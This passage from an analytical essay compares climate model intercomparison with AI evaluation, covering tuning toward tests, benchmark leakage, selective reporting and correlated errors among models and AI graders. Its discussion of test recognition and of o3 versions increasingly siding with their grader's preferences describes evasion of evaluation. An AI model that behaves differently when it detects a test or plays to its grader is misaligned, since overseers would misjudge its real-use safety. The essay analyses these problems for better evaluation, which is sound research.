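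Storage would therefore be a minor expense. Most of the money would pay people to check submissions, answer questions, protect dangerous material and fix the software. NCAR and NOAA lost people who do this kind of work, so the main question about a host is whether it can keep its staff for ten years.

| Host | Who pays | Independence | Likely ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | taxpayers | from developers, but not from politicians | a new mandate, lost staff, or closure |
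| The developers | the companies, which could easily afford it | weak, since they would control evidence about themselves | a company withdraws, or removes a result it dislikes |
| A nonprofit | donors, members or users | depends on who the donors are | the money runs out |
| A federation | each member pays for its own part | no single member controls every copy | slow repairs, uneven copies, and reliance on the largest member |

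A government has a large advantage as host because it may already have the secure facilities and cleared staff that an archive with transcripts about pathogens would need. The developers have plenty of computing and a direct interest in good software, but CMIP's rules would be hard to enforce if they ran the archive. Modeling centers in CMIP also retract their own data, but they have to explain why in public, and anyone can look up a file's history. Without an outside host, a developer could withdraw a correct but embarrassing result and call it a technical error.

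A nonprofit is attractive because it answers to neither side. But climate.us illustrates the difficulties. Former staff of the government website climate.gov set it up in 2025 after the administration fired them. E&E News' *All the climate info that disappeared under Trump* names funding as one of the project's biggest challenges. The old site could also rely on government scientists to check facts for free as part of their jobs, and the founder was unsure whether as many would volunteer for an independent site. An AI nonprofit could probably raise more, since AI companies and people who have grown rich from them give generously to AI research. But that money could make it less independent, particularly if one developer provided most of the budget.

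The best choice is probably a small federation of different kinds of hosts, such as a public institute in one country, a university in another and a nonprofit with several funders. Each could hold a complete copy of the open records, whereas CMIP6's data centers can't each hold all of CMIP6's data. The archive might then lose a host to a change of government without losing any data. The members would still need a joint budget for the shared software. ESGF's long rebuild shows how slowly such work can go when every institution has to find its own money. Developers could provide that budget by paying into a fund several years in advance, with no say over how the archive spends it.

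The archive should also use version numbers and an errata service, as ESGF does. When OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed, it published the finding as an article, and years of earlier scores stayed on leaderboards and in system cards. With persistent identifiers, the archive could show an erratum on a task beside every score that depended on that task.

A federation handles dangerous transcripts worst, because each extra copy makes them easier to steal as well as harder to lose. A reasonable compromise might be to keep them on two secure hosts in different countries and to list each restricted record's identifier, version and score, but not its contents, in the open catalog. If one host withdrew or altered a record, the other would still have the original, and the public could see that the two no longer matched.

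## Tuning models toward the test

An archive can preserve a result without recording how the modeling center got it. A center that knew the right answer in advance may have tuned its model to produce it. Every global climate model needs some tuning. AI developers also know many of the tests their models will face, and they have more ways than climate modelers to prepare for them.

### What climate modelers adjust

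A climate model's formulas for clouds, snow and ocean mixing contain numbers that nobody can measure directly. One is the average speed at which ice crystals fall through all the clouds in a grid cell. Modelers pick a plausible value, run the model, compare the result with observations, and change the value if the match is poor.

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes three stages of tuning. Modelers first tune one formula at a time, often in a model of a single column of air. Next they tune the atmosphere, ocean and land separately, for example by running the atmosphere over observed sea surface temperatures. Finally they join the components and tune the whole model.

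Almost all centers tune their models toward the planet's energy balance. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square meter of sunlight and gives off nearly as much heat. An error of 1 watt in the difference typically shifts a coupled model's temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K. Modelers usually correct it by adjusting clouds, which cool the planet by about 20 watts per square meter. That figure is uncertain by several watts, so a change of 1 watt doesn't contradict any observation. If modelers make ice crystals fall faster, for instance, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space.

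In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modeling centers, and 22 said they adjusted parameters. The energy balance was a decisive target for 70% of them, and average surface temperature for 26%. About two-thirds often adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, and about half adjusted convection. The centers disagreed most about whether to tune to the past century's warming, which was a very important or decisive target for 35% but which 30% would not consider at all. The centers were attending a workshop on tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with the practice than others.

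### Calibration, overfitting and canceling errors

Tuning is legitimate calibration when it finds a better value for an uncertain quantity. A modeler might use detailed cloud simulations to find a plausible range for how fast ice crystals fall, then choose the value in that range that best balances the planet's energy budget.

Overfitting means matching chance variation in the data. Random weather variation alone can change a model's warming over a century by about 0.1 K in either direction, so a center that tuned its model to within 0.02 K of the observed warming would mostly be fitting chance variation.

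Canceling errors are harder to detect because the result can look right for decades. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for warming under slowly rising forcing:

ΔT = F/(κ − λ)

F is the forcing, λ is the feedback parameter from the ECS calculation, and κ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. A model with F = 1.7, κ = 0.8 and λ = −1.2 warms by 1.7/(0.8 + 1.2), or 0.85 K. A second model with the same F and κ but λ = −0.6 is twice as sensitive and would warm by 1.21 K. But if its aerosols cool the planet more, reducing F to 1.19, it also warms by 0.85 K. If greenhouse gases then add 2 watts per square meter to both, the first model's total warming rises to 1.85 K and the second's to 2.28 K.

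CM3, an earlier model from the Princeton laboratory that built CM4, shows how tempting this can be. It warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols had too strong an effect on its clouds. After the laboratory finalized the model, researchers found they could get realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size than observations support.

Hourdin and colleagues consider some canceling of errors unavoidable, and even desirable, because a model with the wrong energy balance is of little use. But canceling errors can slow later improvements. When modelers replace a bad formula with a better one, the error that offset the old formula remains, and the model may match observations less well than before.

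### How one center lowered its model's sensitivity

The best-documented case of tuning toward past warming comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. As Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) explain in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, the institute's modelers fixed several programming errors after CMIP5. The corrected atmosphere had an ECS of about 7 K, twice that of the previous version, because its low tropical clouds disappeared quickly as the planet warmed. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world did. The team didn't want to put the errors back and had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the warming, so in 2014 it set out to lower the ECS to about 3 K.

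Measuring ECS with abrupt-4xCO2 would have taken weeks or months for each attempt, since the ocean has to settle first. The team instead ran the atmosphere alone for ten years over the observed ocean surface, and for another ten over an ocean 4 K warmer. Dividing the change in the energy balance by 4 gave a rough value for λ, from which the team estimated the new model's ECS:

new ECS ≈ old ECS × (old λ / new λ)

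The corrected model's λ was about half the old model's, so its ECS was twice as high, about 7 K rather than 3.5 K. Both runs finished overnight, so the team could check one change after another.

Three kinds of change were especially important:

- More mixing between shallow clouds and the surrounding air. This had by far the largest effect. It moistened the air higher up, so clouds could form there and make up for those lost below.
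- A different humidity threshold for cloud formation. This lowered the ECS but affected rainfall over tropical land, which was already too low.
- More ice in cold clouds. As the planet warms, ice turns to liquid, which reflects more sunlight and limits the warming. But ice clouds let in more sunlight to begin with, which made it hard to keep enough Arctic sea ice.

Partway through the tuning, the ECS climbed back to almost 5 K. The final model, MPI-ESM1.2, has an ECS of about 2.8 K and matches the observed warming very well. The institute also ran a related model with the same atmosphere 100 times, and that model matches the observed warming very well too.

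That match is weak evidence that the model is right, because a test is informative only if a bad model would probably fail it. The team had decided to keep adjusting the model until its warming was about right, even if its clouds responded to warming unrealistically, and didn't require any individual cloud feedback to agree with independent estimates. The match shows that an ECS of 2.8 K is compatible with the temperature record, but it doesn't independently confirm that value.

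The record is still useful for other tests, such as whether a model gets the timing of the warming right, which is harder to tune than the total. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model to work out what would have happened if they had kept the ECS of 7 K and offset it with strong aerosol cooling. The total warming was about right, but the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

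Mauritsen and Roeckner defend open tuning because the alternative is often to tune without saying so. The developers of the previous version avoided changing parameters that they thought affected cloud feedbacks. They also saw little reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the model's warming already looked reasonable. Both decisions let the temperature record influence the model, though few people would call them tuning. Mauritsen and Roeckner also note that CMIP3 and CMIP5 had fewer very sensitive models than chance variation might produce. Centers may have discarded such models, but nobody knows how often.

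This defense is partly convincing. Readers can discount the match if a center publishes its target, but they will probably count it as a success if they don't know about the target. Even when the target is published, though, the match can no longer test the model. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that some centers may keep quiet about their tuning for fear of giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. They asked centers to document their tuning for CMIP6, but the form that CMIP7 requires still has no field for it.

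### Four ways to get a misleading AI score

People often call all of the following "gaming", but they have different causes and need different remedies.

| Problem | What happens | Closest climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | test questions or answers get into the training data | tuning to a published temperature record |
| Selective reporting | a developer tests several variants and publishes the best score | discarding versions that warm too much |
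| Training on similar tasks | a developer trains the model on material like the test | tuning to one measure at the expense of others |
| Test recognition | the model behaves differently because it detects a test | none |

**Leakage.** Before OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 remembered the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5, which had each task and its solution, questioned each model for up to 15 turns per task to try to draw out what it remembered. Another AI model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the clearest cases. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the task and its solution, including the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word.

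This proves that leakage happened but not how much it raised scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of them too. In at least one case, though, the tests required a feature that the task never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought included information about that feature from the software's release history.

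**Selective reporting.** Chatbot Arena, a public website, scores models by having users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could keep the scores of unreleased variants secret. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

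To see how much this could help, they secretly entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, the organization behind the website, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from chance. If a margin of about 20 points either way is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high.

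More votes reduce this advantage. LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears with new votes after release. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is more plausible.

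A developer that picks the variant Arena's voters really do like best keeps that advantage when new votes come in. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between, although even these margins of error overlap slightly. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if other users want what Arena's voters want. But Willison objects that unpublished scores also hide how well a company is doing at building useful models, and that publishing all 27 scores would show this.

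**Training on similar tasks.** Singh and colleagues also trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but with different shares from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions similar to Chatbot Arena's and graded by AI, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other kinds of tasks, which shows that a model can get much better at one test without getting much better in general. LMArena replies that ArenaHard isn't the live website and involves no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on the site would double.

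A developer that trains a model on programming problems isn't necessarily cheating, because the training may make the model better at programming more generally. That would be closer to calibration than to overfitting. Testing the model on a different kind of programming problem would help show which had happened.

SWE-Bench Pro shows how hard it is to judge tuning from scores alone. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A model that failed every task whose flaws can make a correct solution fail could have scored at most about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them. OpenAI had found much less leakage in this benchmark than in its predecessor, but the models may have learned from similar tasks what such tests usually require, which helps with benchmarks but not much with real work. The Decoder reports that the testing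 firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, less than four months after OpenAI had recommended it.

**Test recognition.** While working on the leaked task described above, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Its instructions may have mentioned such tests. Expecting them does little harm in a coding benchmark, but it could ruin the result of a safety test. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time in tests it recognizes and 10% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers would measure a rate of 2.8%. A second model that breaks the rule 5% of the time in both tests and real use would look worse, even though it breaks the rule half as often in real use.

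Apollo's experiment with o3 suggests that training can make this problem worse, since later versions of the model sided more often with the preferences they attributed to their grader. Following those preferences is different from recognizing a test, but it gives a model a reason to look for signs that it is being tested.

### Remedies and who pays for them

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
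|---|---|---|
| Observations made after tuning | overfitting and some canceling errors | trends take years to emerge |
| Experiments outside the observed range | errors that cancel only in today's climate | little or no data to check the result |
| Held-out private questions | leakage | the developer may see them when its model takes the test |
| Freshly written questions | leakage | they cost money and have errors of their own |
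| Disclosure of targets | which successes aren't independent | it depends on honesty |

Climate scientists get new test data every year without having to write new tests. The developers of MPI-ESM1.2 chose their tuning target in 2014, so they could not have tuned the model to temperatures recorded since then. Satellites and weather stations are expensive, but governments would need most of them for weather forecasts anyway. However, scientists can learn little about a trend from a single year. According to CLIVAR, long-term trends are now emerging in many variables and regions, so modelers can compare them with their simulations. Natural swings that last for decades still make it hard to tell how much of a regional trend is due to human influence.

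Researchers can also test models against past climates. Hourdin and colleagues suggest building models with very high and very low ECS that all match recent warming, then running them under the conditions of the last ice age or the warm Pliocene epoch, about 3 million years ago. If a model gets those climates badly wrong, researchers can rule out its combination of sensitivity and aerosol cooling. The AI equivalent is to test a model on tasks unlike those its developer prepared it for.

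AI evaluators usually have to pay for new test data, because somebody has to write each question, work out the answer and check both. OpenAI gives no price for SWE-bench Verified, but the labor involved allows a rough estimate. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select 500. At an assumed $100 per review, those roughly 5,100 reviews would cost about half a million dollars. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark 18 months later, after an audit that needed at least 828 more reviews. It now favors tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, and calls this approach "resource-intensive". But checking is getting cheaper. In an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249.

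Some benchmarks can collect new questions instead of writing them, because programmers report new bugs every day and Chatbot Arena's users constantly ask new questions. But the tests that programmers write for their own projects often make poor benchmarks, and many of the errors in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro came from such tests. Chatbot Arena's questions also reach the developers whose models answer them. According to Singh and colleagues, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the website's data.

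The same thing can happen to private questions. If a developer runs a closed model on its own computers, it can record every question an evaluator sends, so a private test may stop being private after one use. A contract can bar the developer from keeping the questions, and a secure enclave like the one in Google's pilot can stop the developer from seeing them. AIMIP avoids the problem by limiting what participants may train on and testing them on later years, but frontier developers probably wouldn't accept such limits.

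A model can still recognize a test when the questions are private or new, because a new question can look as artificial as an old one. To avoid this, evaluators would need more realistic scenarios, or records of how the model behaves in actual use.

The easiest step would be for developers to disclose how many variants they tested, which benchmarks they used to choose among them, and whether they trained on tasks in the same format as the test. Outsiders would find most of this hard to verify, but a false statement is riskier for a company than silence.

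### Whether a shared protocol makes gaming worse

A shared protocol gives everyone the same test and plenty of time to tune their models to it. In its latest report, the IPCC gave less weight to models that overestimated recent warming. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* raises the concern that a simple cutoff of this kind would encourage centers to tune toward it. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if the whole field settled on one set of measures, the models would agree more closely without anyone knowing more about the climate.

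Modelers can tune toward a test even when there are no observations to compare the results with. The abrupt-4xCO2 experiment has none, yet the Hamburg team adjusted its model to get an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of about 3 K, a standard estimate since 1979. Mauritsen and Roeckner say they were targeting past warming and adjusted ECS only as a means to match it, but the effect on the model's ECS was the same.

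CMIP's best protection against tuning toward the test is that it specifies the experiments but no single score. A center can tune its model to get the right temperature, but analysts can then check rainfall, sea ice or any of some 2,000 other variables. Hassler and colleagues add that a model's rank can change with the set of observations used to evaluate it, so there is no single ranking to tune for. If users need a standard, the beauty-contest essay suggests setting minimum requirements on many measures, because a center gains nothing by tuning far beyond a minimum.

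AI evaluators could do something similar by keeping the method fixed and changing the questions. Each round would add new tasks that meet the same specification and keep some old ones for comparison. If a model scored 80% on the old tasks and 65% on equally difficult new ones, the gap would suggest that the old ones had leaked. The protocol could also limit private testing. Singh and colleagues propose letting each developer test at most three variants at a time and publishing every score permanently. Such limits are more likely to work as a shared rule, because a developer that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage.

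A benchmark can leak even without a shared protocol, as SWE-bench Verified did although developers ran it in different ways. The greater danger would be for an AI intercomparison to publish a single overall score. Companies use scores to sell models, so developers would have a strong reason to tune toward that score, however often the questions changed.

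## When models that agree are not independent

Climate models may agree because their centers tuned them toward the same observations, or because they share code. CMIP accepts any center that runs the DECK and follows the file rules, so its ensemble (the set of simulations that researchers analyze together) depends on which centers chose to take part. Climate scientists call this an "ensemble of opportunity". Many of its members are related, and they aren't a random sample of the reasonable ways to model the climate.

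A group that wants a climate model usually copies an existing one, changes some parts and gives the result a new name. Even centers that write their own code take cloud formulas and parameter values from the same journals, check their results against the same datasets and hire one another's scientists.

### Family trees of climate models

Researchers have reconstructed these relationships in two ways. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, used only the models' output. They measured how similarly surface temperature or rainfall varied across the globe and over time in the models' control runs. A clustering program then built a tree by joining the most similar models first. The tree grouped models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmosphere component, and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) built a similar tree for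 CMIP5. Dunne and colleagues cite the 2013 paper as evidence that today's variety of models grew out of a smaller number of lineages.

In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) searched papers, CMIP records and modeling centers' websites to find out where each model's atmosphere code came from. They traced 167 models, of which 114 had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in 15 countries, but they belonged to only 14 families, or 12 in the version published in 2023.

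Three model families supplied about 70% of the configurations in CMIP6, up from about half in CMIP3 and CMIP5. Their ancestors came from NCAR, the European weather center ECMWF and Britain's Met Office. NCAR publishes its code and ECMWF licenses its own widely in Europe, while models with private code have few descendants outside their own centers. A family's size therefore partly reflects how easily others could get its code, which is weak evidence of the code's quality.

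Two models can produce similar output because they share code or because both are close to the truth, and the output alone can't show which. Documents show shared code, but not how much it affects the results.

### Why thirty models may count as three

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. The average of the N models is then only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

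effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N models count as N independent models if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. Thirty models with ρ = 0.3 count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3), or about three. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. Kuma and colleagues cite an estimate by Pennell and Reichler that 24 CMIP3 climate models were equivalent to about eight independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09.

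The assumption that all pairs are equally correlated fails when models come in families. If 21 of the 30 models are copies of one another and the other nine are independent of them and of each other, the average correlation is 0.48 and the formula gives an effective number of two. But an analyst who counted the 21 copies as one model would get an average worth ten independent models. The formula measures the value of an equally weighted average, which may be much less than the ensemble could provide with other weights.

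If 30 models agree, the reason is unlikely to be a programming mistake at one center, but they could all have inherited the same bad formula or left out the same process. The CMIP6 models' errors in the tropical Pacific show that much of the field can be wrong in the same direction. Agreement is better evidence when the models differ in the part that matters most for the result, such as how they treat clouds when estimating future warming.

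### Relatives that disagree

Shared code doesn't guarantee similar results. The atmosphere component of NorESM2, a Norwegian model, is very close to that of NCAR's CESM2. Yet CESM2 has an ECS of 5.2 K, among the highest in CMIP6, while the NorESM2-LM version of the Norwegian model has one of the lowest, at 2.5 K. Dunne and colleagues add that small changes to a single model's parameters can change its results a lot.

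This is one reason the planners of CMIP7 did not select its models in advance. More than 100 models officially took part in CMIP6, and the planners considered having only some models run each experiment, to save computing, energy and staff time. They decided against it mainly because nobody can tell which models will differ usefully until the simulations exist. The choice would also depend on the variable, since two models can warm in the same pattern but disagree about rainfall. Using more variables doesn't solve this problem, because as the number of measures grows, the overall differences between models shrink and any selection becomes more arbitrary.

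Preselection could also remove models that are useful because they are extreme. Researchers look for links between something they can observe today and a model's future warming, and such links are easier to find when the models cover a wide range. CMIP7 therefore leaves selection to users. It also suggests that centers look for gaps in the ensemble, such as an untried combination of sensitivity and rainfall errors, and contribute simulations to fill them. This takes more computing than preselection, but users can choose only among simulations that someone has run.

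### Equal votes, weights and "hot" models

Users still have to decide how much weight to give each model. The simplest approach, "model democracy", weights all models equally, which favors large families. If two sibling models have an ECS of 5 K and an unrelated model has 3 K, the average is 4.3 K when each model has equal weight and 4 K when each family does.

Kuma and colleagues tried this on real models by giving each family's oldest ancestor the same weight and dividing that weight at every branch. When every model counted equally, average ECS rose by 0.47 K between CMIP5 and CMIP6. With their weights it rose by only 0.06 K, so much of the apparent increase may have come from a change in which families contributed the most models. But the weights increased the gap in average forcing between the two phases from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square meter, so they don't explain every difference.

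Other methods also consider skill, meaning how well a model matches observations. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models*, weighted models by both skill and independence and got less future warming than with equal weights. But skill at simulating today's climate is an imperfect guide to skill at simulating change, and weighting by skill can reward tuning. Weighting by independence can unfairly penalize a model whose developers copied another one because it was good. Kuma and colleagues cite a comparison by Haughton and others in which weighting by skill improved the average but gave a worse estimate of the spread, while weighting by independence improved both.

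The dispute became urgent with CMIP6 because many of its models were "hot", meaning they warmed more than other evidence supported. CLEX (2021), an Australian research center on climate extremes, counted 17 models with high sensitivity. It argued that scientists couldn't reject them out of hand, since some came from well-respected centers.

To estimate climate sensitivity and future global temperature, the IPCC's sixth report combined climate models with observations and simpler climate models, and gave less weight to models that had overestimated recent warming. Other parts of the report still used simple averages of the models, and so did many later studies. Hausfather and colleagues warned researchers about this in a 2022 comment in *Nature*. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* describes the simpler rule they proposed, which is to keep only models whose transient climate response is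 between 1.4 and 2.2°C. That response is the warming at the time when slowly rising carbon dioxide has doubled.

The rule is sensible for someone who needs a projection of global temperature, but it is a poor test of overall quality because many high-ECS models in CMIP6 score very well on other measures. Another objection, from the beauty-contest essay, is that the rule doesn't address why the models warm too much. If other evidence determines the global temperature, the models only add regional detail.

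### Shared errors among language models

AI models also share errors, and answer keys make these easier to count. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Other studies counted the questions that every model missed: *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*

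| Study | Models | Task | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% if models picked wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% if models picked wrong answers at random |
| *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* | 37 | over 12,000 multiple-choice questions | all missed 160; on these, roughly 60% of models typically chose the same wrong answer | 23% if models picked wrong answers at random |
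| Kohli | 9 | judging how 1,000 pairs of sentences are logically related | all missed 51 | fewer than 1 if errors were independent |
| Chen | 67 | 330 math problems | all missed 17 | about 7 predicted from the correlations between pairs |

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated. The corrected similarity is:

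κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of the questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers, and κ still rose with accuracy.

Some of these shared errors may come from the test rather than the models. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and this happens more often with better models. Chen's 17 problems may include such cases, or correct answers that the automatic grader misread. Some questions also have one tempting wrong answer, which unrelated models might all choose. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have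 achieved.

### Where the likeness comes from

Developers use similar methods and train their models on much of the same public text. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, which is direct evidence of overlap in training data. Developers can also train on one another's outputs, deliberately through distillation or accidentally because the web contains more and more AI-written text.

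Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. In Kim and colleagues' largest dataset, sharing a basic design raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7, after accounting for other factors. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their preliminary results suggest that a different design may not be enough to make errors more diverse. To measure the effect of shared data, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different data, which would be expensive at frontier scale.

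Outsiders can't trace the ancestry of closed AI models as Kuma and colleagues did for climate models, because developers don't publish enough about it. They can still use Masson and Knutti's approach, as *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* does when it groups 37 models by their shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Outsiders can't tell whether the cause is shared training data, a common ancestor or a mistake in the records.

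Closely related AI models can behave very differently, as the early and late versions of o3 that Apollo tested did. The same is true of the climate models CESM2 and NorESM2-LM. An AI intercomparison should therefore accept related models, as CMIP7 does, and record how they are related so that users can weight them later.

### Three inferences that shared errors weaken

Suppose ten developers' models all pass a safety test. Each result is still evidence about the model that passed, and nobody needs an average AI model the way governments need an average projection of warming. But the ten passes are much weaker evidence that the test works, or that the next model will be safe, than ten independent results would be. A test that misses a dangerous behavior in one model may miss it in the others for the same reason.

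The effective-number formula can't fix this, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. For example, suppose three models take the same four tests. In one case, all three fail the first test, and a different model fails each of the other three. In another case, a different pair fails each of the first three tests, and no model fails the fourth. In both cases, each model fails half the tests and the correlation between every pair is zero. But all three fail together on one test in the first case and on none in the second. Chen found that real models failed together about 2.5 times as often as pairwise correlations predicted, though the exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures.

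Shared errors also weaken the case for having one model grade another. A grader is likely to mark a mistake correct if it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade others without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

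Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If these are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both models. With ρ = 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%, five times as high.

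Choosing a grader from another model family did little to reduce false agreement in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly. The graders' own accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

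A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and had an average ρ of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Evaluators can catch some shared mistakes without an answer key by asking graders to judge opposite claims separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two graders accept both claims, each has made a mistake. But this test misses graders that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so evaluators also need people to check a sample of the grades.

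The third inference treats the differences between models as a measure of uncertainty, which CMIP shows can fail in either direction. Related models can make the range too narrow, while the hot models in CMIP6 made it wider than other evidence supported. Agreement between AI models can also mislead. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. If ten AI models all predict that a dangerous procedure wouldn't work, a government still needs an expert or an experiment to check.

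## The cost of taking part and the length of the cycle

An ensemble can include only the models whose centers have the resources to run the experiments and finish them in time. CMIP6 made both difficult. CMIP endorsed 22 MIPs for that phase, each with its own experiments and variables, and put them all on one timetable. More than 100 models took part, and the combined data request included 2,063 variables. Dunne and colleagues write that the separate requests came to look like a monolithic one. The centers also tried to finish everything before the IPCC's sixth report, so research that could have waited got the same deadline as the simulations the IPCC needed.

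Storage is the easiest requirement to measure, at over 16 petabytes. Staff time is harder to measure because it is spread across many institutions. For CMIP7, 106 authors from 25 countries worked on the data request, and seven task teams of about a dozen people each helped with the planning before the centers had run anything. Energy use depends on each center's computer and power supply, so a CMIP team is asking centers to report the simulated years, processor hours and energy sources behind their CMIP7 runs to estimate their carbon footprint. CMIP called the basic figures mandatory in October 2025, but by February 2026 it only "strongly recommended" them.

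### What participants said

*CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) summarizes answers from 318 people, including modelers and data users. The most common complaint was late forcing datasets, with 45% dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Delays to the inputs for future scenarios were a particular problem because of the IPCC's deadline. Respondents also found the data request too long and complex, with too many versions. Converting output to the standard format was a considerable burden on centers and may have kept some groups out. Many centers never finished documenting their models, and few users read the documentation.

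Only 14% of survey respondents were dissatisfied with CMIP6's size, and 87% were satisfied with the choice of DECK experiments. Some complained about the number of MIPs, while others suggested new ones. These responses conflict less than they seem to, because someone who only analyzes the files benefits from each extra experiment without having to run it. The survey provides little information about groups that lacked the resources to take part in CMIP6, since 85% of respondents came from high-income countries.

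In March 2024 CMIP asked 28 modeling centers about its plans for the next phase. According to the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024), 27 planned to contribute, with data due by the end of 2026. Eight wanted fewer experiments and 18 didn't, though 11 of those 18 wanted continuing guidance on what to run. One center said the number hardly mattered because it would probably run only the DECK and the future scenarios. In another comment, a respondent wrote that Brazil's space research institute, INPE, could run more experiments if other centers lent it supercomputer time.

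### A compulsory core and a long menu

CMIP7 sets a timetable only for the compulsory DECK and the optional Assessment Fast Track. Community MIPs run everything else on their own schedules. CMIP is working with 40 of them, but it no longer endorses whole MIPs.

The minimum lengths in the protocol by Dunne and colleagues add up as follows, including a seventh scenario that CMIP added later:

| Experiments | Simulated years |
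|---|---|
| Control run | 400 |
| Abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide | 300 |
| Historical run | 172 |
| Carbon dioxide rising 1% a year | 150 |
| Three piClim runs | 90 |
| AMIP run | 43 |
| **DECK total** | **1,155** |
| Aerosols and air chemistry | 1,764 |
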